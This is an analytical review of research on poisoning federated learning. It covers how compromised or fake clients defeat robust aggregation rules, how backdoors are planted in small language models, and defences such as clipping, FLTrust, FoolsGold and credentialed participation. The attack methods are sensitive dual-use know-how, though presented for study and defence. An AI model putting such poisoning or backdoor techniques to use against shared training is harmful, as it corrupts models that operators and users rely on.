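The attack pushes every parameter in the opposite direction from honest training. A fully informed attacker knows which way honest training would move each parameter, but a partly informed one has to guess from the average of its own clients. In one test on a neural network for MNIST, the guess was right for 76 per cent of the parameters, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. With half as many clients in the system and half as many under the attacker's control, it was right for 72 per cent.

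The table gives the share of test examples that the finished model got wrong. Each cell shows the error without an attack, then under an attack with partial knowledge, then under an attack with full knowledge.

| Data and type of model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 14% / 72% / 80% | 12% / 23% / 52% | 13% / 19% / 29% |
| Digits, neural network | 11% / 75% / 77% | 6% / 14% / 23% | 6% / 28% / 32% |
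| Clothing, neural network | 16% / 90% / 91% | 10% / 26% / 28% | 9% / 21% / 29% |
| Tissue samples, neural network | 29% / 73% / 81% | 17% / 69% / 69% | 17% / 57% / 63% |
| Breast cancer records, neural network | 3% / 17% / 17% | 2% / 14% / 15% | 3% / 17% / 18% |

Secrecy helped, but usually not by much. In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the partly informed attacker did at least 84 per cent as much damage as the fully informed one. The largest benefit came with logistic regression on the digits under a trimmed mean, where secrecy prevented almost three quarters of the damage. That model was wrong a quarter of the time with secrecy and half the time without it.

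These figures may understate how much secrecy protects the system. The full-knowledge attack on Krum uses two simplifications that Fang and colleagues describe as suboptimal, so a better attack using the same information might do more harm, though the partial-knowledge attack might also be improved.

The attacker needs some information. When the corrupted clients sent random values from the same range as real updates, error rates rose in only a few cases. But the attacker got most of the information it needed from its own clients.

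A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the effect of knowing the data from that of controlling the updates. The researchers gave a data-poisoning attacker all 6,000 training examples, including those of honest clients, and ten days on a graphics processor to compute the most harmful additions. In central training, its 240 poisoned examples raised the error from 10 to 16 per cent. In federated training, they raised it to at most 15 per cent with a plain average and had almost no effect with the robust rules. An attacker that knew only its own 20 clients' data, but could send false updates, raised the error under plain averaging to 54 per cent. With full knowledge, it raised the error to 69 per cent. Hiding the data therefore took 15 percentage points off the error this attacker could cause, but limiting an attacker to bad data reduced the error far more, even when the attacker could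 see everything.

Fang and colleagues also found that an attack's success can depend on whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Updates built to defeat a trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Updates built to defeat Krum raised the error from 14 to 70 per cent under Krum, but only from 12 to 15 per cent under a trimmed mean. Later attackers have found ways to manage without knowing the rule, so keeping it secret as well may not be enough to protect a system.

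### Simulating the other clients

An attacker in a network of phones also doesn't know when the server will next select one of its clients, or how honest clients will change the model in the meantime. Many rounds of honest training may erase a clipped backdoor that is inserted only once.

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) had the attacker simulate the next several rounds of training before sending anything. The simulation includes a few honest users, with samples of the attacker's own data standing in for theirs. The attacker then looks for the update whose backdoor will survive that training, which means avoiding the parameters that honest users are likely to overwrite. Unlike the attacker in the p-tampering theorem, this one needs no samples from the honest parties' data.

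The server clipped every update. Each round had ten clients. In most tests, one malicious client appeared in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, so the attacker supplied 2 per cent of the updates in that period. With the Reddit data, it appeared in only 50 rounds. The table shows the backdoor's average success rate after the attacker's last appearance, both for the new attack and for the older method of training a backdoor and scaling up the update to the permitted size.

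| Task | Older method | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, clients' data differ | 48% | 74% |
| Photographs, clients' data alike | 59% | 81% |
| Next word on Reddit | 11% | 31% |
| Positive or negative tweets | 27% | 30% |

Guessing what other users would do helped the attacker only slightly on tweets, but clearly helped on the other tasks. An attacker with 100 photographs still planted a strong backdoor when honest users had 500 each. The attack no longer worked well when the researchers replaced the simulated users' photographs with random noise, so the attacker was relying on ordinary data from the right domain to substitute for the data it couldn't see.

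The attack weakened as the number of users per round grew, and with more than 20 it needed more than 100 appearances to succeed. It also weakened as users' data became more varied, presumably because one user's photographs then reveal less about another's. Wen and colleagues designed it only against clipping, which they describe as the defence that industrial systems widely use. Krum and the median largely stopped it but noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. A trimmed mean reduced accuracy less and let the backdoor in, though the backdoor didn't last as long.

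### Attackers who never communicate

The attacks by Baruch's and Fang's groups pool information from all the corrupted clients, which is harder in practice than in a simulation. An attacker with 200,000 phones would need a command server and constant traffic between devices. A firewall might detect that traffic, and the coordination would fail if someone shut the server down. If each phone had to act alone, keeping data secret might again offer some protection.

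*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests an attack in which each malicious client knows only its own data and the global models the server has sent it, not the aggregation rule or which other clients are malicious. The client trains honestly, reverses the direction of the resulting update, and adds as much of this reversed update as it estimates will escape detection. It bases that estimate on how far the global model has been moving between rounds. Honest updates produce this movement, so it tends to be larger when they are large and varied. The malicious clients all run the same program, so they push the model in broadly the same direction without coordinating.

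The comparison below uses MNIST and 100 clients, 20 per cent of them attackers. The figures show how many percentage points accuracy fell from its level of about 95 per cent without an attack. Multi-Krum averages the several updates that Krum ranks highest. In the two older attacks, the attacker could pool the updates of all the corrupted clients, and in the one from Fang's group, the attacker also knew the aggregation rule.

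| Aggregation rule | Separate attackers (XFED) | Pooled attack from Baruch's group | Pooled attack from Fang's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81 | 5 | 85 |
| Median | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 7 | 21 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 8 | 12 |

The attack was almost as effective when the attackers knew only their own data. The older robust rules still prevented most of the harm, so Mouri and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they say that their attack breaks all these defences. A fall in accuracy from 95 to 82 per cent damages a model but doesn't make it useless, as a fall to 14 per cent does. Some newer defences did much worse than the older rules. SignGuard and FLAME, which exclude suspicious clients and average the rest, each lost about 80 points because the malicious updates didn't look suspicious and were included in the average unaltered.

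The defences also did poorly in a larger simulation, with 10,000 clients and 100 of them in each round. The same attack on a model of shopping habits lowered accuracy from about 75 per cent by 45 points when the server used the median and by 40 when it used Multi-Krum. With 100 clients that all took part in every round, the losses had been 36 and 17 points. The researchers suggest that the results differ partly because the attackers' share varies from round to round when the server picks clients at random.

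This result is hard to apply to phones. The attack depends on a sequence of global models, and the paper describes a server that sends each new version to every client. In a real phone network, only the selected devices receive it. A phone selected in 1 per cent of 500 rounds would receive about five versions, many rounds apart. Hospitals would receive every version, but taking over a fifth of them would be much harder than taking over a fifth of the phones.

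FLTrust was the defence that worked best. The server keeps a small set of clean examples (100 in these tests), calculates the update they would produce, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. FLTrust lost 7 points on MNIST and 3 in the larger shopping simulation. Fang and colleagues had tried a related defence, where the server uses 100 clean examples to test each client's effect and removes the most harmful clients. That neutralised their attack on the trimmed mean, but the error under Krum still reached 58 per cent.

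Clean examples can be hard to get when the server is not supposed to hold such data, and they have to be representative. When 70 per cent of FLTrust's examples came from a single class, the shopping model's accuracy fell from 74 to 62 per cent even without an attack.

### Learning without a server

Peer-to-peer learning has no server. Each participant sends its model directly to its neighbours in a network and averages the models it receives with its own. An intruder therefore has no central target to capture, and no single operator handles everyone's updates.

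It also gives the attacker much of the information it would otherwise lack. A dishonest participant receives its neighbours' individual models, which an attacker in ordinary federated learning has to estimate. If everyone is connected to everyone, it sees all the other clients' models, as Fang's fully informed attacker did, but still not their data. If it can wait for the others' models before sending its own, it can set a plain average to exactly the value it wants.

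An attacker sees less in a sparser network, because it sees only its neighbours' models. But its own model is also diluted less when those neighbours average it with others. A participant that weights its own model and those of four neighbours equally gives each a fifth of the average, even if the network has a million members. Honest participants further away will dilute the false model as it spreads, but the attacker's neighbours have little protection. The attacker can also send each neighbour a different model, and there is no server to compare them.

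### Small datasets and large shares

Most of this evidence comes from small, old image collections. MNIST digits are easy to classify, and honest clients training on them soon send similar updates. Baruch and colleagues found that the harder CIFAR-10 task was easier to disrupt, because honest clients' updates varied more and the attacker could make larger changes without standing out. Results on digits may therefore make robust rules look better than they would on a realistic problem.

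Results also depend on how researchers divide the data among simulated clients. In Fang's tests, error rates generally rose as clients' data grew more different, with or without an attack, but in Wen's, more varied data made the attack less effective. Splitting data randomly or by formula can't show which effect would dominate among real users. A few tests divide the data by real person instead. Bagdasaryan's word predictor treated each Reddit user as a client, and Mouri and colleagues used movement data from the phones of 30 volunteers. With six of those 30 clients malicious, the median lost 12 points and the plain average lost 60, similar to the pattern on the digits.

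The weakest point of these experiments is the share of clients that the attacker controls. Fang and colleagues report that their attacks become effective only when this share exceeds 10 to 15 per cent, and most of the results against robust rules use about 20 per cent, which may be far more than an attacker could control on a large phone network. Exceptions include Krum's losses at 5 per cent and the finding by Mouri and colleagues that 5 per cent was enough to break several of the newer defences. The attacks with very small shares were backdoors, and they succeeded against weaker protection. Bagdasaryan's attack with eight Reddit users was against a plain average without clipping, and Wen's was against clipping alone.

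The language experiments were small as well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a network with 10 million parameters, and Wen and colleagues used three-layer transformers, small versions of the type of network behind current chatbots. Organisations adapting a large language model together would normally fine-tune it, which means starting from an already trained model and adjusting it on their own documents. The reasons why a sample suffices should still apply, since every participant would receive the shared model and start from the same point. However, none of these experiments tests that, and a success rate for one planted word is weak evidence of how a backdoor would behave in a model that writes whole documents.

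## Experiments with fake accounts that hold no real data

In most of the attacks that succeed despite secrecy, the attacker uses data on compromised clients to estimate honest clients' updates. Fake clients hold no real data, so keeping data on devices might at least protect a model from attackers who can only create fake clients.

### What a fake client costs and what it learns

Cao and Gong (2022) argue in *MPAF* that fake clients are much cheaper than compromised ones. To take over a phone, an attacker has to get past its anti-malware software or pay for access to devices that are already infected. The attack must then run undetected on someone else's device. An Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a PC, is free, and one PC can run many copies, each fully under the attacker's control. Because the fake clients run in one place, they can also share information without the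 network traffic that might expose a group of compromised phones.

Cao and Gong ran simulations, so they didn't test whether an operator's server would accept emulated phones. An operator can make it harder for emulated phones to join by requiring attestation, hardware-backed evidence that a device is genuine.

When the server selects a fake client, that client receives only the current global model. It doesn't see honest clients' data or updates, and it doesn't know the aggregation rule or the size of the server's training step. A large group of fake clients will still see almost every version of the model. For example, if one client in six is fake and the server picks 144 clients per round, about 24 fake clients take part in each round.

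### Pulling the model towards a bad one

In the MPAF attack, the attacker chooses a model $w'$ that has the same structure as the global model but performs badly, such as one with random parameters. In each round $t$, every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w'-w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number. The update points from the current model towards the bad one.

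Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and compared MPAF with two simpler attacks. In one, the fake clients sent random noise. In the other, they sent the global model's change from the previous round, reversed and greatly enlarged. When the server took a plain average of the updates, ten fake clients were enough for any of the three attacks to reduce the model to random guessing.

A trimmed mean stopped the simpler attacks but not MPAF. On Purchase, a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 types of customer, MPAF cut accuracy by 32 per cent with 100 fakes and by 49 per cent with 250. The simpler attacks, noise and reversed updates, cut it by at most 4 per cent with 100 fakes. The researchers set the trimmed mean using the exact number of fakes, which a real server would not know.

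Extreme values can shift a trimmed mean even though it discards them. In the earlier example with seven clients, the rule dropped the two lowest honest values along with the attackers' two high ones, which shifted the result by 0.2. Attackers can cause a small shift like this in every round, so the outcome depends on whether the shifts add up.

Cao and Gong suspect that the simpler attacks failed because their shifts went in different directions in different rounds and cancelled out. Before any correction by honest training, 100 shifts of 0.2 in the same direction add up to 20, but 100 that go up or down at random typically total only about 2. Reversing the previous update also partly undoes the fake accounts' own work, because that update includes whatever they achieved in the previous round.

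Norm clipping partly reduced the damage from MPAF. In a test on the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, the server clipped every update and then took a trimmed mean. Under attack, the model reached at most 68 per cent accuracy with any clipping limit, compared with 85 per cent without an attack or clipping. Tighter limits weakened the attack further but made the model less accurate when nobody was attacking.

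### One random direction for thousands of rounds

Although MPAF has a fixed target, its updates often change direction between rounds. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that its fake accounts reversed their push on more than 35 per cent of the parameters in every round, in a test on the MNIST digits under a trimmed mean. This is probably because the fakes start pushing a parameter back once it passes its value in the bad model.

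Their own attack, PoisonedFL, pushes the model in a fixed direction rather than toward a target. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and every fake client keeps to that choice until training ends. The direction can be random because moving a trained model far enough in almost any direction ruins it.

The fake accounts must also get past filters that discard unusual updates. Like the attacker Farhadkhani and colleagues describe, they estimate honest updates by subtracting their own effect from the global model's last change. They then make their own changes larger in parameters where honest changes seem large. From time to time, they check whether the global model is moving in the chosen direction more than chance would explain. If it isn't, the server is probably discarding their updates, so they send smaller ones.

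Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. At that ratio of one fake for every five genuine clients, an attacker would need 20 million fakes on a network of 100 million phones. The table shows the percentage of test examples the model got wrong, first without an attack and then under PoisonedFL. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
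|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 2 / 90 | 15 / 90 | 9 / 99 | 34 / 90 | 26 / 95 |
| Multi-Krum | 2 / 75 | 16 / 78 | 11 / 74 | 35 / 90 | 26 / 95 |
| Median | 5 / 86 | 21 / 88 | 17 / 71 | 34 / 90 | 30 / 92 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 / 89 | 15 / 85 | 8 / 54 | 35 / 90 | 26 / 75 |
| Norm clipping | 2 / 90 | 16 / 86 | 8 / 71 | 35 / 90 | 26 / 96 |
| FLTrust | 3 / 89 | 17 / 88 | 21 / 67 | 35 / 89 | 20 / 95 |
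| FLAME | 3 / 89 | 16 / 72 | 12 / 28 | 38 / 80 | 27 / 95 |
| FLCert | 3 / 88 | 17 / 72 | 18 / 44 | 38 / 90 | 25 / 92 |
| FLDetector | 5 / 90 | 21 / 90 | 17 / 99 | 34 / 90 | 30 / 91 |

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a model that guesses at random is wrong 90 per cent of the time, and most of these models were close to useless. The most successful defence was FLAME on Purchase, where the error rose from 12 to 28 per cent.

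The defences failed for different reasons. The median, the trimmed mean and clipping limited the shift in each round, but the shifts added up over thousands of rounds. Multi-Krum and FLAME let through about 32 and 44 per cent of the false updates on Purchase. FLTrust, which had done well against separate attackers in the XFED experiments, gave the average false update as much weight as an honest one. FLDetector removes clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, but the fake clients were very consistent, so it classified all of them as honest. FLCert divides the clients into groups, trains a model for each and takes a vote of their predictions, but the fake clients were spread across the groups and could poison those models too.

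These results are strong evidence against relying on secrecy. Xie and colleagues gave five older attacks access to every honest client's update in every round, yet PoisonedFL usually did more damage without access to any of these updates. On MNIST under a trimmed mean, PoisonedFL caused an error rate of 89 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the best of the older attacks. PoisonedFL did clearly less damage on Purchase under a trimmed mean, where it caused an error rate of 54 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the attack from Fang's group.

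The length of training explains part of the difference. Fang's attack caused high error on MNIST for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, while its updates kept a similar direction. The updates then began to reverse more often, and the model recovered. An attack that looks strong in a short simulation may therefore fade in a longer one, while small shifts that seem harmless at first may persist.

The attack needed fewer fake accounts on CIFAR-10. Sixty, or one for every 20 genuine clients, were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST, the proportion of clients the server selected each round made almost no difference.

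PoisonedFL is an untargeted attack, so ordinary testing before release would reveal the damage. The attacker can stop the operator from getting a usable model, but pushing the model in a random direction can't plant a backdoor. Cao and Gong suggest that fake accounts could pull the global model towards one that already contains a backdoor, but they leave this for future work. To build such a model, an attacker would presumably need suitable data or a model that someone else had trained for a similar task.

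### Defences built for this attack

An operator who knew about PoisonedFL could tailor a defense to it, and Xie and colleagues tested three such defenses. One shrinks the total change that training has made to the model down to a fixed size. This reduced the error on Purchase, but it remained high because the change still pointed in the attacker's direction.

Another detector counts how often each client's updates switch between raising and lowering each parameter. Honest clients' updates switch regularly during training, but those from the original fakes never do. A third detector looks for clients that send nearly identical updates, and the researchers gave it the number of fakes. On CIFAR-10, both detectors identified the original fakes accurately. Xie and colleagues then varied the false updates slightly, either over time or between fakes. With enough variation, the detectors stopped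 finding any fakes, and the model's accuracy again fell almost to the level of random guessing.

The researchers tested the two detectors separately, each in combination with the median, the trimmed mean or clipping. An attacker who had to evade both detectors and a filter such as FLAME at once might have to weaken the attack more. But both detectors need access to individual updates, and counting reversals requires the same client to report repeatedly, which phones seldom do.

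### Training on invented examples

Fake clients can also run the normal training program on made-up data. In *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the attacker uses the global model to produce images that will be harmful to train on. One version creates images for which the model gives all ten classes equal probability. The other picks a class and creates images that the model gives almost no probability of belonging to it. In both versions, the fake clients label the images with a class chosen at random, train on them, and keep their update close in size to the model's last change.

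Updates from training on synthetic data look much more like honest updates than random numbers do. When Huang and colleagues sent random parameters, the Multi-Krum defence let through fewer than 7 per cent of them, compared with 70 to 89 per cent of the updates trained on synthetic clothing pictures.

The simulation had 100 clients, 20 of them fake, and used ten clients per round. Without an attack or a defence, the model classified 82 per cent of the clothing pictures correctly. Under the more damaging version of the attack, its best accuracy was 53 per cent with Multi-Krum as the defence, 60 with Bulyan, 22 with a trimmed mean and 61 with the median. Synthetic images did more damage than real ones with a false label, so the attacker gained nothing from having real data.

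Huang and colleagues measure the attack's success relative to a system with no defence, so any accuracy lost to the defence itself counts as damage from the attack. This effect is probably largest on CIFAR-10. The attack appears to halve accuracy there when the median is used as the defence, from 50 per cent to about 24, but the researchers acknowledge that the median does poorly on these photographs even without an attack.

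The researchers' own defence, REFD, gives the server a set of correctly labelled images, with equal numbers from each class. The server runs every client's model on these images and rejects models whose predictions are skewed towards one class or have low confidence. On the clothing pictures, this brought accuracy back to within 2 points of normal against one version of the attack and about 10 points against the other. These results may slightly overstate how well REFD works, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same images the server used. REFD did worse than other defences against an older attack, Min-Max, which doesn't skew a model's predictions towards one class or lower their confidence.

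An attacker can use the global model to work out what the missing data looks like. Xie and colleagues used the first 40 versions of the model to reconstruct artificial digits, and a classifier trained only on these digits recognised 90 per cent of real ones. They then gave the artificial digits to fake clients in place of real data in two older attacks, but the attacks worked badly. Under the median, the attack from Fang's group caused an error of 5 per cent with artificial data and 8 per cent with full access to honest updates. PoisonedFL, which used neither, caused an error of 86 per cent.

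Fake accounts can also multiply the effect of real ones. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who normally controls 20 of 50 genuine clients and creates five fakes for each. The attacker's genuine clients alter some of their pictures to teach the model one particular mistake, then pass them to the fakes. When clients' data varied widely, the final model mistook the digit 1 for a 7 in 92 per cent of cases. For the same-numbered classes in CIFAR-10, the rate was 64 per cent. This is weak evidence about fake accounts on their own, because the attacker starts with 40 per cent of the real clients and ends up with 120 of 150 participants. The server also uses a plain average with no defence.

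### Looking for clients that are too alike

The median and similar rules fail once fakes are in the majority, and an attacker who can create accounts freely can add enough fakes to make that happen. FoolsGold, which Clement Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't assume an honest majority. It assumes that fakes run by one attacker send similar updates because they share a goal, while real people's updates vary more because their data differ. The server adds up each client's updates over time and compares the totals. If two clients' totals point in nearly the same direction, the server gives both little weight.

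*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested FoolsGold in a simulation with ten hospitals. The model predicted from patients' records whether they would die in hospital. Its score was the chance that it rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. Without an attack, the model scored about 0.87 with a plain average and 0.89 with FoolsGold. In the attack, fake hospitals joined in round 10 of 50.

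When all the fake accounts sent the same random numbers, FoolsGold gave them no weight. The score stayed at 0.89 even when 15 fakes made up 60 per cent of participants, whereas the median failed completely against ten fakes.

The attacker then added independent noise to each fake's update. With enough noise, the fakes' updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which had something in common because the hospitals were all learning to predict the same thing. FoolsGold began to treat the honest hospitals as the suspicious group. Five noisy fakes held a third of the weight when they joined and all of it by the 26th round, and the score fell to 0.46. Krum still scored 0.90 against ten noisy fakes. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can choose updates that defeat it.

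FoolsGold is also hard to use on phones, because it needs a history for each client and a typical phone system keeps none.

### Admitting only licensed hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues propose controlling who can take part. A licensing board or health ministry checks each hospital's documents and issues it a signed digital credential. In every round, the hospital records a fingerprint of its update in a registry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The registry accepts entries only from hospitals with valid credentials, and the server averages only the updates that match an accepted entry.

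The table compares this identity gate with other defences against a more realistic attack. Unlike the fakes that sent random numbers, each fake hospital in this attack trained normally on 5,000 real patient records, but with deaths and survivals swapped. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to rate survivors as higher risk than patients who died.

| Defence | 5 fakes, 10 real hospitals | 10 fakes, 10 real hospitals |
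|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Norm clipping | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity gate, then plain average | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The gate rejected all 15,785 updates that fake accounts tried to register during training, regardless of what the updates contained. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from the design. If the issuer is honest and the server follows the rules, a hospital without a credential can't influence the model. The experiment shows that the software enforces those rules.

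The gate doesn't stop a licensed hospital from poisoning its own updates. When the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, the average score over three runs fell to 0.75, and one run ended at 0.48. When the two largest hospitals did so, the average was 0.41. Taking the median of the updates that passed the gate held the score at 0.89 in both cases, because the gate kept dishonest hospitals in the minority. Nobody tested this combination against a backdoor or insiders who planned their updates together. The ten hospitals were also created by dividing one hospital system's records, although their death rates ranged from 0.1 to 10.5 per cent.

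A careless or corrupt issuer could let fake accounts back in by giving credentials to hospitals that don't exist. The blockchain can't prevent this, but it keeps a public record of whom the issuer approved. That record would cost about $28 per round for ten hospitals on the main Ethereum network, and 14 cents on a network built on top of it. Ordinary digital certificates would keep fake accounts out just as well for almost nothing, if the hospitals trust whoever runs the server to check the certificates.

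### Counting people without naming them

A person with a rare disease may give up much more privacy by proving who they are than a hospital does by proving that it is a hospital. Huang and colleagues describe a study that has to advertise for participants because nobody has a list of patients. People may want to join anonymously because they fear higher insurance premiums or losing their job. Anonymity also offers some protection against poisoning, since an attacker who doesn't know who the participants are can't easily take over their devices. But if participants don't have to identify themselves, the organizers can't distinguish 50 patients from one person with 50 accounts.

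Anonymous credentials offer a partial solution. An issuer checks a person's identity once and signs a credential. The person can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. This alone would let someone use the same credential 50 times, so a scheme that limits each person to one submission per round adds a tag calculated from the credential's secret and the training round's number. If somebody submits twice in round 40, both submissions have the same tag and the server drops one. In round 41 the person has a new tag, which the server can't link to the old one.

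Fake clients are almost free to create now, but with such a scheme, an attacker who wanted 240 of them would have to buy, borrow or steal 240 people's credentials, or deceive the issuer 240 times. An independent issuer would also make it harder for a dishonest server to invent clients to spy on real ones.

Someone still has to check identities, and whoever issues the credentials learns who applied, even if they never learn what each applicant submitted. In the rare-disease study, the list of applicants is sensitive. A general proof of identity, such as a passport, would reveal less, but it shows only that the applicant is a real person, not that they have the disease, so the attacker's friends could enrol too. A doctor's certificate would exclude them, but then the issuer would know that everyone on its list was ill. Credentials also don't stop a real patient from sending a false update.

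Anonymous membership proofs also need more testing in this setting. Tertulino and colleagues released software for these proofs but did not evaluate it. The software's tags depend on the number of accepted submissions instead of the training round.

Tags that change every round also weaken security, because the server can't build up the histories that FoolsGold needs or recognise a client that it caught cheating earlier. Letting each person keep one tag throughout training would fix both problems. But the server could then link all of that person's updates to one pseudonym, and together they might reveal far more about the person than any single update would.

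## Simulations at the scale of deployed systems

Most of the attacks that defeated robust aggregation rules controlled about a fifth of all clients. On a keyboard app with a billion users, that would be 200 million phones. If real attackers control far fewer, updates from honest users may dilute the malicious ones enough to protect the model, even where secrecy does not protect it.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) tested this with attackers of a size they considered realistic. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard is one of the paper's main examples.

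### Which attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks by attackers who can't see honest clients' data. They classify these attackers by whether they send false updates or only corrupt the data on a device, whether they can see the global model, and whether they act once, before training starts, or adapt as training goes on.

The answers give eight combinations, and the researchers keep two. They rule out two because anyone who can send false updates has broken into the device and can therefore see the model. They rule out three more because an attacker who can see the model could also send adaptive false updates, the most powerful option, and has no reason to choose a weaker one. An attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to, which rules out a sixth. The two remaining attackers are one who corrupts data once without seeing the model and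 one who fully controls some devices and adapts in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could corrupt the training data on up to about 0.1 per cent of clients and send false updates from up to about 0.01 per cent. They base these limits on the cost of an attack. To send false updates, an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, pay for access to phones that are already infected, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware software and Android's abuse checks. Engineers would have to keep the malicious code working as the target app changed, and they could probably make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a tenth of all clients or more, but could probably also take over the server.

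These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, including at a Google workshop, rather than from counts of infected phones. They are percentages, but most of an attacker's costs depend on the number of phones. In a system with a billion clients, 0.01 per cent is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. In a system with a million clients, it is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500. The engineers would cost about the same in both cases. The limits are therefore more convincing for Gboard than for an app with 50,000 users, where an attacker would need only five phones to reach 0.01 per cent.

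### Accuracy under small attacks

The simulations used three datasets. To get enough clients from FEMNIST, which has handwriting from 3,400 people, the researchers divided each person's examples among ten clients. The table shows the results when the server took a plain average.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs | Purchase records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
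| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| With bad data on 0.1% of clients | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| With false updates from 0.01% of clients | 73.4% | 82.9% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. The results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 percentage points from bad data and 2 from false updates.

Simple defences removed nearly all of the damage. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack at these shares caused a loss of more than 1 point. Even with 1 per cent of clients compromised, the loss stayed below 1 point in most tests. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with false updates from 0.1 per cent of clients, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and the loss with clipping was less than 5 points. But clipping takes much less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every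 pair of updates and so makes about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients.

Limiting how many examples each client may train on worked well against bad data. With this limit, the attack had almost no effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 when up to 1 per cent of clients were compromised, even when each held 1,000 times as much data as an average honest client. The official training program can enforce the limit on the phone, but an attacker who has replaced that program can ignore it.

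The claim that plain averaging is "highly robust" is harder to accept. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would matter to a business, yet according to their introduction, false updates reduced accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase.

Their measure of accuracy also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. They recorded the best accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined in round 400 would keep its best score from the first 399. They report that, under plain averaging, a single selected attacker stops all further learning. With 0.01 per cent of FEMNIST clients compromised, the server would pick an attacker about once in 200 rounds, so the model probably trained undisturbed for long enough to get a good score. An operator who saved and tested every version could go back to the best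 one, so the measure has some practical meaning, but it doesn't show that training recovers from the attack.

For systems that connect a few organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that each held data from many users, some of whom supplied bad data. The bad data had almost no effect, whether the dishonest users were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations. The researchers didn't test organisations that send false updates, which they consider an impractical threat because banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. Those safeguards may make such an attack unlikely, but if it happens, honest organisations' updates do little to dilute the false ones. In the hospital simulation by Tertulino and colleagues, one large hospital whose data had reversed outcomes was enough to damage the model.

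### How often the server picks an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of large systems to the way the server selects clients. Suppose that a system has 1,000,000 clients, that 100 of them are compromised, and that the server picks 1,000 at random for each round. Each client then has a one in 1,000 chance of taking part, and the probability that a round contains at least one attacker is about

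$$1-\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

In the table, the share of compromised clients is fixed at 0.01 per cent. More than 90 per cent of rounds include only honest clients, but the chance that a round includes a compromised client rises with the size of the round.

| Clients per round | Chance that a round contains an attacker | Expected number of such rounds in 500 |
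|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2 or 3 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 197 |

The simulations used 25 or 50 clients per round, but Shejwalkar and colleagues say real systems may use up to 5,000. They noticed that larger rounds strengthened the attack on plain averaging. With 1,000 clients per round, an attacker would take part in about one round in ten, and a model trained without clipping would have little time to learn between attacks. Plain averaging would probably fail at a share of attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic.

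If the server clips each update to a maximum length of $C$, one of the 1,000 clients in a round can move the average by at most $C/1{,}000$. Over 3,000 rounds, the server would pick the 100 compromised phones about 300 times in total, so together they could move the model by at most about $0.3C$, which is less than the length of a single full-sized update. If the attacker's aim was to make the model worse in general, updates from honest clients would probably correct much of this.

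The dilution doesn't depend on hiding users' data. A company that collected everyone's typing centrally and trained on a random sample of users in each round would get the same dilution. The simulated attackers never saw honest clients' data, so these experiments can't show how much more damage the attackers would have done with it.

The calculation assumes that the server chooses at random from all phones. Real servers may choose only from phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and an attacker can keep 100 phones in that state all day. If only a tenth of honest phones are available, the attacker's share of the available phones is about 0.1 per cent, and the chance that a round contains an attacker rises from 9.5 to about 63 per cent. An operator can reduce this advantage by limiting how often each phone takes part, if it can recognise returning phones.

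### Fake clients and late attackers

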